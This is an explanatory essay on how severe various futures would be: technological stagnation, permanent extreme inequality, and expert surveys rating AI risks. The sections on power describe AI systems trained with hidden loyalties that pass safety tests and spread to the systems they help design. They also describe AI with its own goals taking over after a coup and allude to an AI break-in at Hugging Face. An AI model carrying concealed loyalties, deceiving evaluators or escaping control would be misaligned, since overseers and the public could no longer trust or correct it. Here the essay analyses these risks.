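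The exposure to danger causes about 90,000 times as much loss as the wait. If progress would have been safe, this plateau destroys almost 10 percent of the future, the lowest proposed threshold for an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's exchange rate depends on the future being long. *Summary*, a forum post about the philosopher David Thorstad's work, describes a model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. If that risk is 10 percent, humanity can expect to last about ten centuries, so removing one percentage point of this century's risk gains about ten years, not ten million. In that model, even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human existence. Reducing this century's risk has astronomical value only if the risk in later centuries eventually falls close to zero and stays there, so it matters whether a stagnant world could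 ever become that safe.

### Whether standing still is safe

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity could not safely stagnate at its current level of technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains his reasoning: people can already build nuclear weapons and engineer pathogens, but have no real defence against either, so a stagnation lasting millennia would give them thousands of years in which to destroy themselves. The review adds that faster progress helps only if it brings the defences sooner and not deadlier weapons, and nobody can be sure that it will.

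He thought stagnation was possible for two main reasons. New discoveries keep getting harder, and he assumed that each doubling of technology takes about four times as much research effort as the one before. Birth rates are also falling, so the supply of researchers may eventually shrink. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* takes him to argue that stagnation is inevitable, but neither trend would prove that. AI also weakens the second reason, since the number of AI researchers doesn't depend on the birth rate. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, describes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that automated researchers could speed up progress dramatically.

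In a 2020 economics paper, Aschenbrenner argued that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique written with input from the economist Philip Trammell, raised some strong objections to the paper's model. Aschenbrenner and Trammell then developed a new model.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a hazard rate, the chance of a human-caused existential catastrophe in a given year, which depends on the current level of technology. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e⁻ˣ. In a stagnant world the hazard rate never changes, so X grows without limit and the chance of lasting survival is zero. At 0.1 percent a year, the paper's figure for today, humanity would have a 37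 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years and about a one-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

Growth can reduce the risk, because richer societies can spend more on safety. Once people are comfortable, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more output to reduce risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich. In their simulation, the hazard rate rises for about another 25 years and then declines, giving a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Leaping ahead by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

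Under the simulation's settings, lasting survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. If it grew as the fourth power, it would never stop improving, but the hazard rate would fall so slowly that catastrophe would still be certain.

These results assume that the danger comes from having risky technologies. If it comes from developing them, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "transition risk", stopping is the safest choice. They compare this risk to drawing balls from an urn in which a few are deadly, where someone who stops drawing is safe. In a version by the economist Charles Jones, each advance is like a round of Russian roulette, and speeding up brings the rounds forward without changing the total risk.

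The real world surely has both kinds of danger. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high. But even if catastrophe is certain under stagnation, it could be a very long way off. The 2024 version cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one-in-870,000 chance of ending humanity each year. If its technology added no more risk than that, a stagnant world would last for hundreds of thousands of years on average.

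A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised the related objection that, if today's risk is low, stagnation might be better than climbing a very high "risk mountain" to reach safety. But on a view that values a billion-year future, even a steep climb is eventually worth attempting, because the alternative is to stagnate until something goes wrong.

The objection works better as an argument for a temporary plateau. Suppose the climb has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, but a pause to work on safety would cut that to 5 percent. If the pause carries an extinction risk of 0.01 percent a year, it improves humanity's chances of survival as long as it lasts less than about 1,700 years. At 0.1 percent a year, the limit is about 170 years. Counting the benefits lost to the delay hardly changes either figure.

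Whether pausing technology would make survival more likely depends on whether safety work continues during the pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve every year regardless of technology, while each technological advance adds danger. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of survival to zero. The example's formula gives a 37 percent chance of survival if technology is frozen, compared with 14 percent if it grows with the square root of time. Stagnation is safest here because safety measures keep improving while technology stands still. If safety work stopped too, catastrophe would be certain, as in the usual case.

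AI could also break the link between wealth and safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth makes extinction more likely. If people gain little from becoming ever richer, a planner in this model will accept very little extinction risk, however fast the growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same feature of human preferences to explain why rich societies would buy safety. They assume good policy and accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their conclusion.

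*Safe Stasis Fallacy* sensibly argues that society would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing. But the dangers of a halt aren't always greater than those of progress, and people have to compare them case by case. Evidence about growth and risk can support a very long or very short pause, but it gives little support to stopping forever.

### Scoring Scenario 3

The description of Scenario 3 leaves out how long the stagnant world lasts. A generous assumption is that it survives until Earth becomes uninhabitable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that this would give it hundreds of millions of years, while a civilisation spread among the stars could last for hundreds of trillions.

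On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even the generous version of the stagnant world scores almost nothing. It uses one of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems, for about a millionth of the available time. If every other system could support at least as much value, the score is at most about 10⁻²⁸.

Results vary more on bounded views, which put a limit on value. Under the formula used earlier for such a view, 1 − 0.2ˣ, common-sense utopia (a hundred billion people in one star system) scores 0.8. Scenario 3 has a tenth as many people, so it would score 0.15 (x = 0.1) if their lives were equally good and 0.08 if their lives were half as good. Stagnation can therefore score poorly even on a moral view on which common-sense utopia is mostly-great.

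A view that limits the value of each life and then takes the average rates a stagnant future much more favorably. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, extra consumption raises wellbeing by less and less, up to a maximum. At today's level of consumption, a person is two-thirds of the way from a life no better than death to that maximum. If average wellbeing is what matters, and consumption is a fair measure of it, Scenario 3 scores about 0.67.

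Any of these scores could be too high if "no further progress" includes moral progress. The stagnant world might keep tens of billions of animals in factory farms every year until it ended. Someone who thinks the animals' suffering outweighs the good in human lives would have to score the scenario below extinction, and lower still the longer it lasted.

Other people care only about those who will exist whatever happens. Which individuals are born centuries from now depends on how history goes, so on this view hardly anyone in the distant future loses anything through stagnation, but people alive today might. Bostrom assumed that people alive today had about 40 years left on average, and argued that it would be overconfident to give them less than a 1 percent chance of living long enough to share in a vastly better future.

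Suppose that chance is 1 percent, that the lucky outcome is 1,000 more good years each, and that stagnation guarantees 40. The best feasible future would include the 1,000 years, so stagnation would score 0.04. But people's prospects beforehand were worth 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 49.6 years, so stagnation takes away only 19 percent of what they could expect. This view therefore gives stagnation a very low score without making it an existential catastrophe at the usual thresholds. According to Faster, Please!, Jones's work on AI has a similar exception, in that people who are wary of risking extinction for more wealth might accept more risk for longer lives.

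The last column of the table shows the results of Greaves's test with thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. The results for the bounded views rest on the assumption that humanity's prospects would otherwise be worth 0.5.

| Moral view | Score for Scenario 3 | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | At most about 10⁻²⁸ | Yes, unless prospects were already almost worthless |
| Bounded, based on total value | 0.08 to 0.15 | Yes at 50 percent, no at 90 percent |
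| Bounded, based on average wellbeing | About 0.67 | No, an improvement |
| Only people who will exist anyway | 0.04 | No |

### The case for a modest world

Many people would find it perverse to call a peaceful, comfortable world a catastrophe on any of these grounds. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermists would put even an ecologically balanced paradise lasting hundreds of millions of years on a par with nuclear war, only because it never built a vast digital civilisation. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* attributes this view to the assumption that "bigger is better".

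A defender of the modest world can go further and argue that stagnation has no victims, since the people who would have lived around other stars never exist. The residents may also have most of what makes life good, such as health, friends and time. Many people would refuse to trade this world for a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction, which commits them to scoring it above 0.5.

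This is a serious case against the linear view, but it conflicts less with concern for the long-term future than The New Republic suggests. If each generation chooses a modest life and leaves the next free to choose differently, the society is on a plateau but has not stagnated permanently. Even if it waited a million years before doing anything more ambitious, it would use up only a thousandth of a billion-year future. Someone with a linear view could readily accept that delay, provided the society was safe.

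Safety is the harder condition to meet. To have an even chance of lasting 500 million years, a society must keep its average extinction risk to about one in 700 million a year. That is more than 800 times lower than the upper estimate of the risk from natural disasters alone, so a lasting paradise would probably need better defences against asteroids, eruptions and disease than exist today.

A modest society could develop those defences without getting richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people can hold consumption steady and devote every gain from new technology to safety. Under the simulation's settings, doing so from today would give humanity about a 95 percent chance of long-term survival, compared with 65 percent if consumption keeps growing. That choice isn't available in Scenario 3, because technology stops advancing too. At the 0.1 percent annual risk assumed for today,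 the scenario's comfortable world would last about a thousand years on average.

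## Whether a very unequal future is a catastrophe

In permanent inequality (Scenario 4), a few thousand people hold nearly all resources and power forever, but nobody is poor. Unlike the stagnant world, this one may keep advancing. Ordinary people may live far better than anyone does today, though they have almost no say in what happens.

People could describe Scenario 4 in opposite ways. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes two futures with similar technology. In "Futurama", AI reduces poverty and gives more people access to healthcare and education. In "AI-Dystopia", it destroys jobs, enriches a tiny elite and makes surveillance much easier, and people can no longer resist oppression by refusing orders. Aaronson and Barak point out that some people might see Futurama where others see AI-Dystopia, much as people today disagree about whether modern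 capitalism is a triumph or a disaster. Which one a person sees in Scenario 4 will depend on whether they look at living standards or at who holds power.

People who call a very unequal future a catastrophe could mean that inequality is bad in itself, that it wastes resources which would do more good for people who have less, or that it lets a few people's values shape the whole future. These claims lead to very different severity scores.

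### Inequality as bad in itself

*No Easy Eutopia* describes a future in which some people live short, natural lives while others live extraordinarily long and wonderful enhanced or digital ones. If inequality is intrinsically bad, such a future could be a moral catastrophe even if everyone in it is glad to be alive. *Convergence and Compromise*, also from Forethought, mentions egalitarian views on which making well-off people better off can make the world worse. Neither essay endorses these views.

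Scenario 4 is a good test of this view because nobody in it is poor. Suppose an accident destroyed most of the owners' wealth and nobody else gained anything. The world would be more equal, so on this view it would be better in at least one way. Many philosophers find that implication absurd, and their objection is called the levelling-down objection. An egalitarian can reply that a change can be better in one way and still worse overall.

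The claim would have to be very strong to make Scenario 4 an existential catastrophe by itself. Suppose an equal version of the same world would be a best feasible future. Anyone who scored the unequal version below 0.5 would then have to prefer a 50-50 gamble between the equal version and extinction over the unequal version. Probably few egalitarians would prefer the gamble.

### What everyone else could have had

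A more common complaint is that the owners have much more than they can use well. Economists usually assume that extra resources improve a person's life less as that person gets richer. One rough way to measure the waste is to treat wellbeing as the logarithm of resources, with today's average standard of living at 0 and each tenfold increase in a person's resources adding one unit.

Suppose average resources grow ten-million-fold, and 1 percent of people hold 99 percent of them.

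1. With equal shares, everyone would gain 7 units.
2. The richest 1 percent each have 99 times the average and gain about 9 units.
3. Everyone else has one ninety-ninth of the average. That is still about 100,000 times today's average, a gain of about 5 units.
4. The average gain is 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.04 units.

Inequality therefore reduces the possible gain of 7 units by about 1.96, or 28 percent. If resources grew only a thousandfold, equal shares would add 3 units, and the same inequality would still reduce that gain by 1.96, or 65 percent.

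| Growth in average resources | What the poorer 99% have, compared with today's average | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredfold | About the same | 98% |
| A thousandfold | 10 times | 65% |
| Ten-million-fold | 100,000 times | 28% |
| A trillionfold | 10 billion times | 16% |

The share lost falls as the world gets richer because the loss in units stays fixed while the gain grows. On a logarithmic scale, a person who has one ninety-ninth of the average loses the same number of units whether the average is high or low.

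Scenario 4 has far fewer owners, but their number matters less than how much they leave for everyone else. If 5,000 people out of ten billion held 99 percent of the resources, the loss would be 29 percent of the possible gain, almost the same as before. If they held all but a millionth, the loss would be 86 percent, even though everyone else would still be ten times as rich as today's average person.

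These percentages are measured from today's living standard, so they aren't scores on the scale that starts at extinction. To convert them, suppose that life at a tenth of today's average is no better than never existing, and that the equal world is a best feasible future. The equal world is then 8 units above extinction, and Scenario 4 scores 0.75 if everyone else keeps 1 percent of the resources and 0.25 if they keep a millionth.

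Measuring wellbeing as the logarithm of resources may exaggerate how much an unequal future wastes. It implies that going from 100,000 times today's resources to ten million times improves a life as much as going from today's resources to 100 times as much. If wellbeing has a ceiling, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, people with 100,000 times today's resources would already be practically at it, and sharing more equally would add almost nothing.

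But the table assumes that the owners' share stays the same. If their wealth grew at 10 percent a year and everyone else's at 5 percent, the fraction of the gain lost would settle at about half, however rich the world became.

### Whose values decide

On a linear view, neither of these complaints matters much. As with stagnation, living standards in a single star system barely affect the score. What matters is how people use each galaxy, regardless of who owns it. If R is humanity's total resources, s is each owner's share and q is the value that owner produces per unit of resources, then:

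value = R × (s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + s₃q₃ + …)

If every owner produces the same q, the total is R × q whether ten billion people have equal shares or one person owns everything. A monarch who filled the universe with flourishing lives would do far better than a democracy that left it empty.

Concentrated ownership doesn't necessarily lower the expected value of the future. Suppose one person in 100 would use resources perfectly and the rest would waste them. Equal ownership would produce 1 percent of the possible value for certain, while a single owner picked at random would have a 1 percent chance of producing all of it. The expected value is the same in both cases, so anyone arguing against rule by a few needs a further reason to expect worse results.

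One reason, which Forethought raises, is that a small group may include nobody with good values, and so nobody to trade on their behalf. If one person in a million wanted to do what is best, a world of ten billion would contain 10,000 such people, but 5,000 owners picked at random would have only a 0.5 percent chance of including one. If the figure were one in 1,000, the 5,000 owners would almost certainly include at least one, but five rulers picked at random would have only a 0.5 percent chance of doing so. The absence of such people matters most on bounded views, where trade works best.

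Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, gives a reason that also applies on linear views. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. In the article's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so if they act alone, they will all choose simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

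A lone dictator has nobody to make this deal with and would fund only the simulations. The few thousand owners in Scenario 4 might or might not cooperate. With 5,000 equal owners, the deal is worthwhile only if each values private projects less than 5,000 times as much as the shared good, and Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible.

The argument has important exceptions. Each owner would prefer that the others pay, so the deal probably needs a government that can tax them. Some people spend a fixed share of their money on good causes, so a better deal wouldn't make them give more. With some other preferences, spreading resources more widely can even reduce spending on shared goods. The shared goal could also be worthless or cruel. A dictator might fund shared goods after all if they believed similar decision-makers elsewhere in the universe would tend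 to make the same choice.

How the owners got their power also matters. People who seize power may be unusually ruthless, although someone thinking about the very long term might seize it for idealistic reasons. People who get rich by saving for centuries might be better because, as Forethought notes, altruists have more reason to save than people who want to spend money on themselves. But a patient person can be selfish or badly mistaken. Whatever their motives, owners whom nobody can challenge have little need to defend their views, so they are less likely to discover their mistakes.

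### Wealth that keeps concentrating

AI could lead to a world like Scenario 4 through ordinary saving and investment. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, wasteful heirs or taxes interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers to be useful. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to use them, so as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise.

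Full automation would remove that limit. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and nearly all income would eventually go to their owners. Those who saved more or earned higher returns would pull further ahead every year. Large investors already have better access to private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The United States has a coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push the coefficient to something like 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, and higher still if the rich saved more and earned higher returns.

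The main economic reply is that capital can take a larger share of income without taking all of it. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that labour's share falls to zero only in two extreme cases, when people have no comparative advantage in any task or when capital keeps growing faster than labour without limit. The second case requires returns to stay high enough to reward saving, however much capital accumulates. Scarce land could prevent that, and so could rapid progress, because investors have to replace machines that quickly become obsolete. Capital's share might then level off at 60 or 70 percent.

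The difference matters for Scenario 4. If wages stayed at 30 percent of income and everyone earned about the same, the loss in the ten-million-fold example would be only about 7 percent. But a few thousand people who received the other 70 percent could still have enormous political power.

Trammell and Patel think a steep tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality, provided governments coordinate so that investors can't build their robot factories elsewhere. They also think democracy could survive without human labour, because ordinary people's ability to cause destruction could still give them power. A researcher on gradual disempowerment objected in a comment on the essay that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government that feared such weapons would also have a reason to keep its population small and closely controlled. The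 objection is strong, because a democracy that relies on everyone being dangerous doesn't sound stable.

### Power that someone seizes

A coup could produce the same concentration of power much faster. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to obey. Advanced AI could replace them in three ways that help someone seize power:

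- A head of state could staff the army and government with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI company could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which pass safety tests and then pass the same loyalty on to the systems they help design.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into military robots.

Afterwards, strikes and protests might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new rulers could even replace their own allies. Forethought argues that they might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future. If their country were far ahead in AI, they might also gain control of the rest of the world. Scenario 4 requires both that they stay in power indefinitely and that they control the world.

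Forethought also offers the main counterargument, which is that AI systems won't blindly obey leaders by default, and there will be pressure to make them follow the law. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and companies could check their models for hidden loyalties. With these safeguards, the risk could be very low. A powerful leader might remove some of them, but probably not all.

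Would-be rulers also have to trust their own AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one person argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for AI with goals of its own to take over, because few humans would be left to restrain it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that current systems are not perfectly obedient. A failed attempt to create Scenario 4 could therefore end in rule by AI or in extinction.

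One part of the argument became less hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic developed a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a plotter would need fewer accomplices to cause targeted disruption. Withholding a dangerous model protects the public from misuse, but it also leaves powerful capabilities with a small group. Nobody has attempted a coup this way, so the model is evidence about what AI can do, not about how likely a coup is.

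### Power that slips away

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

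If AI does the work, those reasons weaken. Companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less need to listen to voters. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they stay rich but lose control over nearly everything else. Most people also lose control in Scenario 4, but in relative disempowerment there may be no human owners in charge either. Even if living standards never fell below today's, Kulveit and colleagues would regard this as an "enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct most resources towards their own goals.

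Critics have focused on that difference. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked how shareholders would lose their wealth if AI systems did what their owners wanted. The reader argued that companies run by AI would pay their profits to shareholders, who could spend them however they liked, and so expected power to concentrate among a few people, as in Scenario 4. One of the researchers replied that investors already have little idea what their companies are doing. The researcher thought shareholders were most likely to lose their wealth because people might give AI systems legal rights.

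Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory treats society as too passive. The theory includes feedback that makes the problem worse but omits feedback that would slow it down, such as public opposition, political conflict and changing attitudes to AI. People often respond to what they expect a technology to do, so they might organise against a loss of power long before it happened. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that the same economic pressures would undermine it. Jedlička's historical examples show that people have shaped earlier technologies, but in those cases economies and armies still needed people.

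These arguments suggest that Scenario 4 could become permanent, though none of them shows that it is likely. In the past, wars, revolutions and careless heirs have broken up great fortunes. But owners with loyal AI could suppress revolts, and Trammell and Patel expect rich families to put their wealth in trusts that stop their descendants from spending it.

### When rule by a few is existential

On a linear view, a permanent version of Scenario 4 is an existential catastrophe if the owners' values are poor enough. The table applies Greaves's test to four invented versions, comparing each with prospects worth 0.5 and with more pessimistic prospects worth 0.1. The lower figure is close to the top of MacAskill's estimate for a future in which humanity survives.

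| What the owners do, permanently | Score | Change if prospects were worth 0.5 | Change if prospects were worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create suffering on a vast scale | −1 | −300% | −1,100% |
| Spend nearly everything on private projects of little value | 0.02 | −96% | −80% |
| Use 30% of resources almost perfectly and waste the rest | 0.3 | −40% | +200% |
| Use nearly everything well | 0.9 | +80% | +800% |

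The cruel version is existential at any threshold. The selfish version is existential at a threshold of 50 percent in both columns, but at 90 percent only if humanity's prospects were otherwise good. The version in which owners use 30 percent of resources well is a large but lesser loss compared with good prospects, and a big improvement on poor ones. That improvement doesn't make it right for anyone to seize power, because people can have a right to govern themselves even when someone else would produce a better future.

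A future with selfish owners can score better on bounded views than on other views. Under the formula used earlier, it would score 0.96 if the owners filled just two star systems with flourishing lives. But if the view counts good and bad separately, carelessly allowing a single miserable system would cut that score to 0.16.

Permanence matters as much as the owners' values. If a selfish group lost power after 1,000 years, with the distant galaxies still untouched, very little would be lost through the delay. A small chance of escape, as in Greaves's dictatorship cases, makes much less difference. But if the owners had already divided up the galaxies and sent out AI systems to hold them, ending their political rule might not undo the damage, because nearly all the resources would be gone.

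## How experts have rated the possible outcomes

In late 2025, a panel of AI experts estimated an 18 percent chance that AI would concentrate power with catastrophic results within five years. They gave higher estimates for AI-enabled weapons and for dangerous abilities in the AI systems themselves. These estimates depend heavily on what researchers count as catastrophic. Most surveys also provide little information about futures that are comfortable but disappointing.

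### Twenty-four risks over five years

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

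The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals, but each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of the scale described earlier, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who was unsure whether a risk would do moderate or enormous damage could put points on both.

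They did this twice. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. With business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
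|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Mitigations lowered the average severity rating of every risk by about half a point or slightly less. Experts still gave five risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). They gave no risk less than a 5 percent chance. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to profit from it.

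Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same average severity rating, 3.49, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities were about five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. The severity levels are ordinal, so their averages mean little. The estimated chances of catastrophe avoid this problem, but they depend on where the top severity level begins.

### What a catastrophe can be

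An outcome is catastrophic on this scale if it kills more than a million people or costs $100 billion, about $12 for each person alive. The researchers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion in a pilot, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. This created the gap in the scale, which is why the power failure's $30 billion loss has no level.

Ordinary harms can reach even the higher threshold if they add up. One expert doubted that mitigations could keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Losses at that rate would total $100 billion over five years, which a rater would call a catastrophe only when adding the years together.

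The experts also disagreed about the baseline. One asked whether to count all the harm that follows from using AI, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members are then less likely to get a transplant. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, some of those patients might not have gotten a transplant anyway.

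The researchers note that the top severity level groups "authoritarian lock-in" with a million deaths, though a lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths. This could change how the risks rank. Suppose every catastrophe from power centralisation were a lock-in, and every catastrophe from weapons killed a million people. If a lock-in is as bad as a million deaths, the expected harm from power centralisation is equivalent to 180,000 deaths (0.18 × 1 million), slightly less than the 210,000 from weapons. If a lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the expected harm is equivalent to 18 million deaths, about 86 times that from weapons.

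Small changes to the descriptions of each level could also move a risk across the 10 percent line, which the researchers chose only as a convenient reference point. Sampling error alone could do the same, since the 95 percent confidence interval for false information, for example, runs from 8.9 to 18.1 percent. Only 34 of the panel's members claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above the line after mitigation.

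No one can combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. With 18 risks of 10 percent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if the same events caused them all. The researchers expect the outcomes to be correlated and didn't ask about the combined chance. Some categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped to build a biological weapon would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

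### A check against forecasters

The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be unusually worried about it, particularly in the areas they chose to rate. The researchers accept this and describe the figures as a summary of beliefs rather than reliable frequencies.

As a rough comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a separate panel's estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert said 62 percent and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16 to 18 percent by then.

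That is lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities alone, even though a threshold of 50 deaths is far easier to reach than one of a million. The Delphi experts could count lost rights and damaged democracies, and could add up many small harms, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they do suggest that the Delphi figures are somewhat high. General pessimism among AI experts doesn't explain the difference, because superforecasters were no more optimistic than the experts here.

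Experts give much lower probabilities when the threshold is higher. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people. For 2030, the median expert gave it a 0.08 percent chance if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 percent. The top level of the Delphi scale covers both a disaster of this size and a $100 billion loss, so most of its "chance of catastrophe" probably comes from much smaller events.

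The same forecasters also estimated the chance of an observable political change. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is some evidence that experts outside the Delphi panel also worry about power centralisation. The forecast doesn't cover whether those regimes would be permanent, which is what could make such a future existential.

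### Five grades for the long run

Researchers have also asked about good outcomes. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Respondents are told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent probability among five grades for the long-run effect on humanity. AI Impacts published the 2022 averages in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) and the later figures in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

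| Long-run effect on humanity | Average, 2022 | Average, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 14% | 9% | 5% |

The 2023 survey had 2,704 answers to this question, compared with 559 in 2022. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 edition would be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The 2023 figures therefore reflect opinion from before several years of rapid progress.

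The share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022. The share who gave them at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

The five grades are hard to match to the scales in earlier sections because only the two extremes have examples. Someone could grade permanent stagnation "on balance good", because most people would be better off than today, or "more or less neutral", because nothing further would happen. Common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, is surely "extremely good" by ordinary standards, but it scores almost zero on a linear view. The 23 percent chance of an extremely good outcome therefore can't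 be read as the chance of a near-best future.

Wording also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked separate groups how likely different causes were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The average answer was 16.2 percent for "future AI advances" and 19.4 percent for the narrower "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", although a narrower cause can't be likelier than a broader one that includes it. Both figures are well above the 9 percent for all extremely bad outcomes. Some respondents may have thought disempowerment was less than extremely bad, or having to divide 100 percent among five grades may have lowered the figure for the worst one.

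### Bad futures that people survive

Two other sources deal more directly with lost potential. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reports asking roughly 117 people how likely each of two causes was to make the future "drastically less" valuable, and 44 responded. The average answer was about 30 percent (median 20 percent) for too little technical research on AI safety, and about 40 percent (median 30 percent) for AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended.

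Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent, partly because respondents disagreed about what "drastically less" means. One person answered 20 percent to both questions as a compromise. That person would have given a lower number if the phrase covered only futures in which AI destroys the world, and a higher one if it included a wonderful future that could have been far better.

These figures also leave out many ways the future could fall short. Bensinger's first question compared the future with one in which humanity makes an enormous effort on AI safety, rather than with the best achievable future. A world with perfectly safe AI could still stagnate, or a few thousand people could own nearly everything in it. Someone who answered 20 percent might therefore expect a mediocre future in most of the remaining 80 percent.

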